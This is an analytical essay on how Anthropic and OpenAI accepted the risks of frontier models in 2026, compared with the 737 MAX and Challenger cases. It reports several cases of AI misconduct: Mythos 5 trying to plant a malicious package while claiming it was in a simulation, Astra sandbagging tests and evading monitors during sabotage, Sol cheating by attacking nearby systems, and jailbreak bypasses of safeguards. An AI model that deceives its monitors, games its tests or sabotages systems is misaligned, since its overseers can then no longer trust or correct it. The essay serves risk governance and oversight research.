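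The argument about misalignment is the most elaborate. Anthropic calls a model's reasoning misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, and if it could affect what the model does. Honest mistakes don't count. Anthropic then distinguishes misalignment it already has reason to expect from unknown misalignment, and divides the unknown kind by whether it would appear in many situations or only in particular ones. For each kind,

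risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the risk | Anthropic's claim about prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Catastrophe is likely to be averted (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very unlikely to exist in severe form (Claim 3) | Catastrophe is somewhat likely to be averted (Claim 6) |
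| Unknown, in particular situations | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Catastrophe is likely to be averted (Claim 5) |

Three further claims support the table. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade oversight without being noticed. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough ways a catastrophe could happen. Anthropic lists eight, from quietly holding back effort on safety research to undermining decisions in major governments. Claim 8 is that there is little risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers.

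Unlisted hazards would enter the argument at Claim 7, which is one of its weaker steps. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that dealing with eight dangers one has thought of gives little assurance about those one hasn't. He also points out that much of the damage in the OpenAI incidents was incidental to what the models were trying to do, whereas Anthropic's scenarios mostly concern intentional harm.

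### Adding up ratings made of words

Anthropic attaches no probabilities to most of these ratings, so a reader has to judge how the words combine. Claim 3 rests on four arguments:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The way Anthropic trained these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
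- The tests of the models' alignment make it unlikely.

Anthropic concludes from these arguments that such misalignment is *very* unlikely. This is legitimate if the arguments are independent. Suppose an observer starts at even odds, and each "unlikely" argument divides the odds by four and each "somewhat unlikely" argument by two. The four together make the odds 64 to 1 against, a probability of about 1.5 per cent. But the two stronger arguments, from experience and from testing, both assume that staff would have noticed the misalignment. Without those two, the odds are 4 to 1 against, or 20 per cent.

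The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from any one source. If Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" under Claim 8, it can't rate the overall risk as "very low", provided the words mean the same in both places. Yet Anthropic writes that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating. Mowshowitz noticed the inconsistency, but nobody can say how much it matters because the ratings have no scale.

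### The weight on covert capabilities

Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of its other claims fail too. It repeatedly argues that staff have seen no sign of some dangerous behaviour and probably would have if it existed. This reasoning holds only if the model can't hide the behaviour.

The numbers above can show how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Claim 1 is wrong. If it is right, the chance of severe, widespread misalignment is 1.5 per cent, and Anthropic would prevent the catastrophe 60 per cent of the time. If it is wrong, the chance is 20 per cent, and Anthropic would prevent the catastrophe only 10 per cent of the time, since it wouldn't know that anything was happening. Then

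P(unprevented) = (0.95 × 0.015 × 0.4) + (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 1.5 per cent

About 60 per cent of that total comes from the small chance that Claim 1 is wrong, so better evidence for Claim 1 would lower the total more than further work on the other claims would.

The evidence for Claim 1 comes mostly from tests. Claude models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when it was safe to do so. Like any test of ability, these tests measure only what the testers managed to elicit, and the abilities tested here would help a model fail on purpose.

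Anthropic states four limitations. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Models may also recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and misalignment confined to particular situations may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

Two other findings weaken Claim 1. During training, a fault repeatedly let a model's written reasoning influence its rewards, which can teach a model to write reasoning that the grader will reward. The fault affected 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes that it made Mythos Preview's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic had also thought several times that it had removed such faults, but then found more.

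The other finding came after publication. Of the four incidents in its own tests, Anthropic worries most about one in which Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to put a malicious package into a public software library. The model wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation, but it had clear evidence that it was not in one and acted as if it knew that. A monitor that trusted its written reasoning would have been misled, whether the model was deceiving others or itself.

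### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's verbal rating of risk had been rising before August. In an April update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk very low "but higher than for previous models". In the system card for Mythos 5, it first described the risk from misalignment as "low". On 25 June it corrected this to "very low", the rating in the body of the document (Anthropic, 2026, change log). Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

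Anthropic chose the higher rating in August because recent incidents had made it less certain, although it held that its claims, taken at face value, made the risk from its listed pathways very low. This was sensible, because the incidents were surprises, and a company that has just been surprised should trust its own argument less. When a risk estimate is near zero, doubt about the argument behind it also raises the expected risk.

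The change is hard to interpret, though, because Anthropic doesn't define the boundary between "very low" and "low". The risk might have doubled or risen a hundredfold. Mowshowitz would have chosen "medium", and nothing in the scale shows that he is wrong. The system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives the same explanation, "increased uncertainty" after the incidents, so Anthropic had not regained its earlier confidence.

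Later evidence hasn't settled whether newer models are safer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive Claude model in the institute's scenario and that its successors behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree on whether the successors improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. If recognition explains the improvement, the better results are evidence for one of Anthropic's four limitations.

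### A filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The conversations were exempt because they were labeled as internal traffic. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges without the classifiers.

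These people probably posed little danger. If one person in a million wanted to build such a weapon, a group of 50,000 would have a 5 per cent chance of containing one. Anthropic was rightly more concerned that it might have similar gaps elsewhere. Suppose a filter lets through 1 per cent of the dangerous requests that it checks, but 5 per cent of traffic bypasses it. About 6 per cent of dangerous requests then get answered, six times as many as the filter's test results suggest. A developer that tests only the filter will miss most of this residual risk.

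The gap also means that Anthropic relied on a partly missing safeguard when it accepted a risk in February. It has since changed its February rating for known kinds of weapon from "very low" to "low". That correction is honest, but it came six months after the decision. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading, describes the correction as quiet.

### Research tests that ran out

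Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with less confidence than before, because its best tests had become saturated. Saturation had also been a problem in February, when, according to METR, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Even if all 16 had agreed, up to 17 per cent of their colleagues might have disagreed, at 95 per cent confidence, and the answers were probably not independent because the staff shared an office and an employer.

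By August Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 and Model 2 scored 62.8. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85. Model 2 is well below that, but it scored eight points higher than Mythos Preview, the best earlier model, and three more gains of that size would take a model past 85.

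The formal threshold, by contrast, is reached when automation doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to help. Anthropic treats this as an early warning of something much worse, a self-reinforcing acceleration equivalent to scaling up its work between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. It judged that its models had not yet reached the threshold.

METR had much better access than most outsiders when it examined this judgement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". The two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

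The disagreement matters because Anthropic plans to have certain work done by the time a model reaches the threshold. It plans to have finished ambitious security projects and to have in place complete records of its AI development, systematic assessments of alignment, and internal attack testing that finds more jailbreaks than its public bounty programmes do. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had made only marginal progress on these. If METR's suspicion is right, the deadline had passed before Anthropic published its assessment. Under a rule like the one OpenAI applied to Astra, which treats a threshold as crossed if the company cannot rule that out, METR's finding would have been enough to treat this threshold as crossed.

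### Benefits, approval and outside review

Anthropic decided by comparing risks and benefits, and it concluded that its continued development of AI passes this test. The benefits it lists include its delayed and restricted release of Mythos Preview, its refusal to support certain military and surveillance uses, its backing for safety laws, its alignment research, and the information it publishes. It also argues that it sets an example for the industry.

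Some of these benefits are real, but they come from having a careful company at the frontier and would be much the same if Model 2 were twice as dangerous. An argument that doesn't depend on the size of the risk can't show that a particular risk is acceptable. Anthropic also didn't quantify the benefits, so only an alarming risk rating would clearly have outweighed them.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve such assessments. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review but had not when Anthropic published the assessment. METR reviewed two parts of it anyway, more than two months after publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic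 removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can find flaws in an argument but can do little to check the facts behind it, which is a serious limitation when the main claim is that nothing has been missed.

Anthropic did not name any result that would make it withdraw Mythos 5 or stop using Model 2. Strong evidence against Claim 1 would presumably make it reconsider, because so much else depends on that claim. But Anthropic did not set a score on a test of covert capabilities that would lead it to do so, and Mowshowitz expects the company to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it. The August document records recent changes to the wording of two thresholds, one for automated research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

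### What ALARP and a numerical limit would have asked of Anthropic

ALARP would have shifted attention from the rating to the safeguards that Anthropic had not adopted. Running the weapons filters on contractors' conversations was clearly practicable, because Anthropic already ran them on other traffic. The company's monitoring of its own staff's AI use still had gaps, and its protection against theft did not extend to attacks by the most capable states. Under ALARP, Anthropic would have to close each gap or show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It also couldn't wait until a threshold was reached. If keeping complete records of AI development is reasonably practicable, it would have to keep them now. The benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier would not enter the calculation, because they don't affect the cost of a safeguard.

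Setting a numerical limit would have required defining "low". Anthropic comes closest to doing so in its estimates for new biological weapons that would do far more damage than COVID-19. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Its overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the result of multiplying these ranges if there are ten such groups.

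That is a yearly risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year, which is within that range. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 100 million a year for a catastrophe that killed a million people, and the whole range would be above it.

These are the chances of the event from any cause, so Anthropic would next have to estimate how much its models add. Even at the bottom of its range, its models would breach that limit if they raised the existing chance by more than a five-hundredth. No available test could detect so small an effect. Anthropic would have to argue publicly for a looser limit or admit that it couldn't show compliance.

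### Astra from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's decision was about one model and took less than a month from first warning to release.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra has reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It tightens controls and pauses internal work that doesn't meet them. |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face attack. Its largest planned training run is still on hold. |
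| 28 August | It restarts a large training run. |
| 1 September | It rates Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release. |
| 3 September | It releases Astra. |

OpenAI took the first step quickly. It saw the decisive test results over a few days, reached its conclusion one evening and announced it the next day. It also told the US government that it would delay the release. This may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

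The attack on Hugging Face changed how OpenAI handled Astra, although Astra took no part in it. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run that used tools. After the attack, it extended the monitoring, isolated its research systems more strictly, and required staff to pause an activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

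Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI similarly believed that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it paused because developers often test models with those safeguards off. Anthropic's incidents had happened in the same way, so its reply did not address part of the problem.

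The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. OpenAI first gave Astra a standard set of known software flaws to exploit, and it scored 100 per cent. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws during these tests. In expert-led tests, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

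### What justified the release

OpenAI required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its framework had not specified what this meant for a Critical model, so OpenAI had to work out the requirements while preparing Astra for release. It decided that the safeguards had to stop malicious users from using Astra for serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions by Astra itself. Both requirements are reasonable, but criteria are supposed to be set in advance so that a developer doesn't write them while a product is waiting for release.

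To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, used filters, set stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker with ten independent attempts, each with the remaining 8.5 per cent chance of success, would still get through at least once 59 per cent of the time, so the case for accepting the risk depends heavily on the other safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that the restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work.

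For harmful actions by Astra itself, the main argument was that the model was better aligned. OpenAI built tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. The strength of that result depends on the number of tests. If there were 100, the true rate could still be up to 3 per cent by the rule of three. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This is a clear improvement, but Astra still misbehaved outside the tests modelled on the incident.

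As a second layer, OpenAI monitors Astra whenever a customer lets it use tools, and can stop it automatically.

### The residual risk OpenAI stated

The *Safety overview* reports its most important weaknesses in this second layer. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and inferred from this that the problem may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

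These are the sort of covert capabilities that Anthropic claims its own models probably lack. Anthropic's argument would have failed if its tests had produced the same results. OpenAI could go ahead because it had argued instead that Astra is disinclined to misbehave, with monitoring as further support.

The evidence that Astra is well aligned comes from tests, and OpenAI had just shown that Astra can manipulate a test undetected. OpenAI answers that Astra evaded its monitors mainly when told to, and that it respected restrictions more often than Sol in other tests. This is a fair point, because a model can have an ability without being inclined to use it. But a model that was inclined to manipulate tests could also pass the tests for that inclination. OpenAI partly acknowledged this when it called for ways to audit alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

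OpenAI announced the decision in the company's name. Under its framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes such decisions on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. In August it had said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's abilities. The government had notice but could not veto the decision, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* described the August pause as a fragile norm without a referee. Neither of the September announcements gives conditions under which OpenAI would withdraw Astra, although its governance framework requires it to record them. Plausible conditions include a jailbreak that unlocks the advanced cyber abilities, or Astra evading monitoring without being told to.

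### What ALARP and a numerical limit would have asked of OpenAI

Under ALARP, OpenAI would have had to consider the next safeguard as well as those it chose. The obvious one was to keep Astra with selected defenders for longer before general release. Suppose another month would have cost $500 million, including the value of defensive work that customers could not do in that time, and that a severe attack would cause $200 billion of damage, in line with OpenAI's own definition. With a disproportion factor of 10, OpenAI could have refused the delay only if it could show that waiting would lower the chance of such an attack by less than 1 in 4,000. It may have been able to justify refusing, since it had already accepted heavy monitoring costs and a delay, but it published no comparison of this kind.

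A numerical limit would have required OpenAI to turn its test results into a chance of harm. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe attack each year. Suppose also that people make 10,000 serious attempts at misuse a year, that 8.5 per cent of these get past the model's refusals, and that each attempt that also gets past every other layer of protection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a severe attack. If the other layers stop 99 per cent of the attempts that reach them, the yearly chance of a severe attack is about 1 in 120. The other layers would have to stop about 99.99 per cent to meet the limit.

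OpenAI could dispute each of these inputs, and its restrictions on advanced cyber work might make the last one far smaller. But the calculation would at least have shown OpenAI that it needed to measure, before release, how often a determined attacker gets through all the layers together. OpenAI would also have needed a separate estimate for attacks that Astra starts on its own. The best available figure for those was zero, from tests that the model may have been able to recognise as tests.

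## Keeping, revising and withdrawing an acceptance

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced what would make it withdraw the models it accepted in the summer of 2026. Both need such conditions even if their decisions were right, because the evidence behind a decision goes out of date. Nobody can say how quickly this happens under deep uncertainty, so an acceptance should lapse on a fixed date unless somebody makes the case for it again.

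### How an unchanged model gains abilities

A model can become more capable after release without any change to its weights, because people keep building better software around it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write such software, called a harness or scaffold, for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini had to answer questions about what characters in a story believe and want. Each builder model revised its harness over several rounds, using 5 per cent of the questions. On the full set of 3,900 questions, the best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49 to 91 per cent.

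Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning steps into ordinary code, sorting questions by type and enforcing the answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, the best harnesses exploited regularities in the questions, so part of the gain probably wouldn't carry over to other work. The abilities tested also weren't dangerous. But a developer that had tested only the bare model would have badly underestimated what its users could get from it. Builders that reasoned for longer also wrote better harnesses, which suggests that a strong new model can make older models more capable. A developer should therefore re-examine its old models when a strong new one appears, even if a competitor released it.

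Developers know that later tools can bring out more of a model's capabilities, but their frameworks give few details on how to allow for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's account of later enhancements at 25 per cent, and noted that reasoning models can often become more capable just by using more computing power per answer.

### An expiry date, triggers and someone to act on them

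An expiry date takes effect even if nobody has foreseen or noticed the danger, while every other trigger depends on somebody detecting something. The developer should still name those other triggers and the response to each in advance, because people who have to invent a response during an incident will be tempted to wait. The table shows what a developer might write for a hosted model.

| Event | Response fixed in advance |
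|---|---|
| A new elicitation method doubles a test score | Admit no new customers, and repeat the tests within two weeks |
| A confirmed attack uses the model | Cut off the type of use involved on the same day |
| A safeguard fails or turns out to be missing | Recalculate the residual risk without it, and restrict access until the result meets the criterion |
| Customers want to connect a new tool, or a new group wants access | Sign a new acceptance record first |

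One person on duty should be able to stop access alone, and should not be punished if the alarm proves false. Restoring access should require several people to agree. The developer also has to rehearse a withdrawal, to learn how long it takes and what happens to customers who depend on the model. If a hospital relies on the model, an acceptance that lapses overnight could cause harm, so a better default may be to limit access to a smaller group of users when the acceptance expires. Very short terms also cause a problem, because reviewers who must renew an acceptance every fortnight will soon stop reading it.

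Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to discuss whether internal deployments it approved in between still look reasonable. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Both triggers for the separate analysis concern new models, so neither covers a new way of drawing abilities out of an old one. The timing rules also don't end a model's deployment if a report is late.

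### Signposts and triggers in adaptive planning

Planners who deal with rising seas and uncertain river flows have worked on this problem for longer. In 2001 Warren Walker and colleagues proposed a method now called dynamic adaptive planning. Planners put an initial plan into effect and choose quantities to monitor, called signposts. They also prepare contingency actions to take when a signpost reaches its trigger value, as the online guide Uncertain Futures describes.

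In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues later combined this with maps of the order in which planners can take different actions, and applied the result to water management in the Rhine Delta. Such a map would be useful for an AI release because it shows which steps rule out others. A developer can move between vetted and general access, but it can't withdraw weights once they are published.

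Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, point out that an adaptive policy works only if people detect the change and then act. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* gives two criteria for a signpost, timeliness and reliability, and detection involves a compromise between them. Suppose bypasses of a developer's safeguards occur independently, and the developer normally confirms two a month and wants to know if the rate has tripled.

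| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average wait for the alarm once the rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bypasses in a month | 48% | 1.4 months |
| 8 bypasses in a month | 1% | 3.9 months |

The lower trigger is better if a false alarm leads only to a week of extra testing. If the only available response is to withdraw the model, managers will press for the higher trigger and lose two and a half months of warning.

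### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. Engineers at the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not fully understand it until after the crash, according to an inspector general's report quoted by The Columbian. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, FlightGlobal reports. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing redesigned the software.

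In December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS as it was. Even with the directive in force, it expected more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths among 4,800 aircraft in 30 years, according to the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives an estimate of 15.4 crashes, but over about 45 years.

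The FAA never meant to accept 15 crashes. It expected a fix by July 2019, so it was accepting about seven months of risk. With the committee's figures, the yearly risk per aircraft was

15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.00011

At that rate, the fleet of 387 aircraft in service by March had about a 1 in 40 chance of another fatal crash in the seven months before the fix. This makes the decision easier to understand, but the risk was still high by aviation standards. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the rate was about 36 times the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

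The estimate also assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would react correctly, within 10 seconds according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds and called the result catastrophic. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about this. If 10 crews in 100 failed instead of one, the chance of another crash before July would rise from 1 in 40 to about 1 in 5.

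Somebody could have checked this assumption quickly. Confirming a failure rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 crews without a failure, but detecting a large error takes far fewer. If 30 per cent of ordinary crews would have failed, a simulator trial with ten crews would have had a 97 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

The FAA also put no limit on how far the risk could grow. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, increasing the fleet by about 60 per cent. An acceptance limited to the aircraft already in service would have prevented that increase.

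Warnings during those months changed nothing because nobody had decided beforehand how to respond to them. On 17 December Boeing told the FAA that it had not analysed false readings from a single sensor in its failure assessment, and that it had judged repeated activation of MCAS no worse than a single activation. Boeing concluded that it had broken no rules, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in a draft review. In February 2019 FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". The committee never established which senior officials had seen the December estimate, and the FAA's head of aviation safety said he wasn't familiar with its details.

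On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. This second accident was, in effect, the only trigger for grounding the aircraft. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) dates the grounding order to 13 March. The House Transportation Committee (2020) noted in its preliminary findings that China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

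The committee's staff, writing with hindsight, were highly critical of the FAA. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, said the agency had believed that the emergency directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. A later government review, summarised in AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, found that after the second crash the FAA had waited for better data and had not overruled its own staff. It also found that the FAA's guidance on assessing risk after an accident was a decade old, and that the agency had too few measurements of how people behave in the cockpit, which was the subject of the most important assumption.

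### What a developer can take back

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, much as the FAA could ground every 737 MAX under its authority with one order, but it has no such control over published weights. If someone discovers a dangerous ability two years later, every copy will have it. A developer that publishes weights in effect accepts the risk indefinitely, so the evidence for publishing should allow for years of improvement in elicitation rather than six months.

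Even hosted access is only partly reversible. Switching off the model stops further use, but attackers still know about the software flaws it found for them, and rivals keep any models they trained on its answers.

Anthropic had to withdraw two hosted models in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

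The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to identify software flaws. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before release, but the government received the report within three days of the release. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

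The case is good evidence that a developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model. It also showed that Anthropic couldn't remove one group of users without removing them all, a weakness that a rehearsal might have revealed. The company and the government hadn't agreed on what should trigger a withdrawal. Whether or not the order was justified, the model had already been withdrawn when they were arguing about how serious a bypass has to be to warrant that step.

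Anthropic has since proposed a scale, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help, how little effort they take to use, and how easily people can find them. The scale would make a useful signpost, but the proposal doesn't yet give a score at which access stops. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" immediately. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A developer that waited for this before acting would be as late as the FAA was.

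On 26 June, before general release, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and said it planned to make the model generally available within weeks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but had not produced a complete attack unaided. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the limits of such tests as a reason for releasing in phases, but objects to lasting government control of access. Delaying wider access is easier than withdrawing it, because few customers yet depend on the model.

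### How uneventful renewals lower the standard

An expiry date achieves little if each renewal is looser than the last. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first seen damage to a ring in 1981, on the shuttle programme's second flight, though the design allowed for none. That shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and judged it tolerable. They did much the same after later flights, until they saw such damage as normal rather than as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the procedures, which makes the gradual change hard for the people involved to notice.

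A run of safe outcomes is a poor reason to relax. A shuttle programme with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 38 per cent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, and Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th. A safe record can also be partly luck, as when Anthropic unknowingly left a weapons filter off some conversations for 11 months.

Suppose the developer in the earlier acceptance record renews its decision twice. Its filter originally stopped 97 per cent of misuse attempts, and a rate below 95 per cent was to trigger a review.

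| Review | Attempts stopped | Trigger in force | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First renewal | 94% | 95% | No attack has followed, so renew and lower the trigger to 92% |
| Second renewal | 91% | 92% | No attack has followed, so renew and lower the trigger to 90% |

Neither renewal looks reckless compared with the previous record, but the share of attempts that get through has tripled, from 3 to 9 per cent. A reader can see the increase only by comparing the latest record with the first. Other warning signs are unresolved items that reappear in every record, temporary exceptions that keep being extended, and a dissent field that is no longer filled in although the problem remains.

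Loosening a trigger is sometimes justified. If testers examined the extra attempts that got through and found that none gave an attacker anything useful, the developer would have learned something about the danger. The fact that no attack has followed is much weaker evidence. A sensible rule would let reviewers tighten a trigger at any time, but loosen it only on evidence that could have counted against loosening, and with approval from someone who did not sign the original acceptance.

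Anthropic will face this choice with Fable 5. It set the model's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it plans to reduce these false alarms because they frustrate customers. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but Anthropic would need to measure the remaining margin against the one it had at launch.
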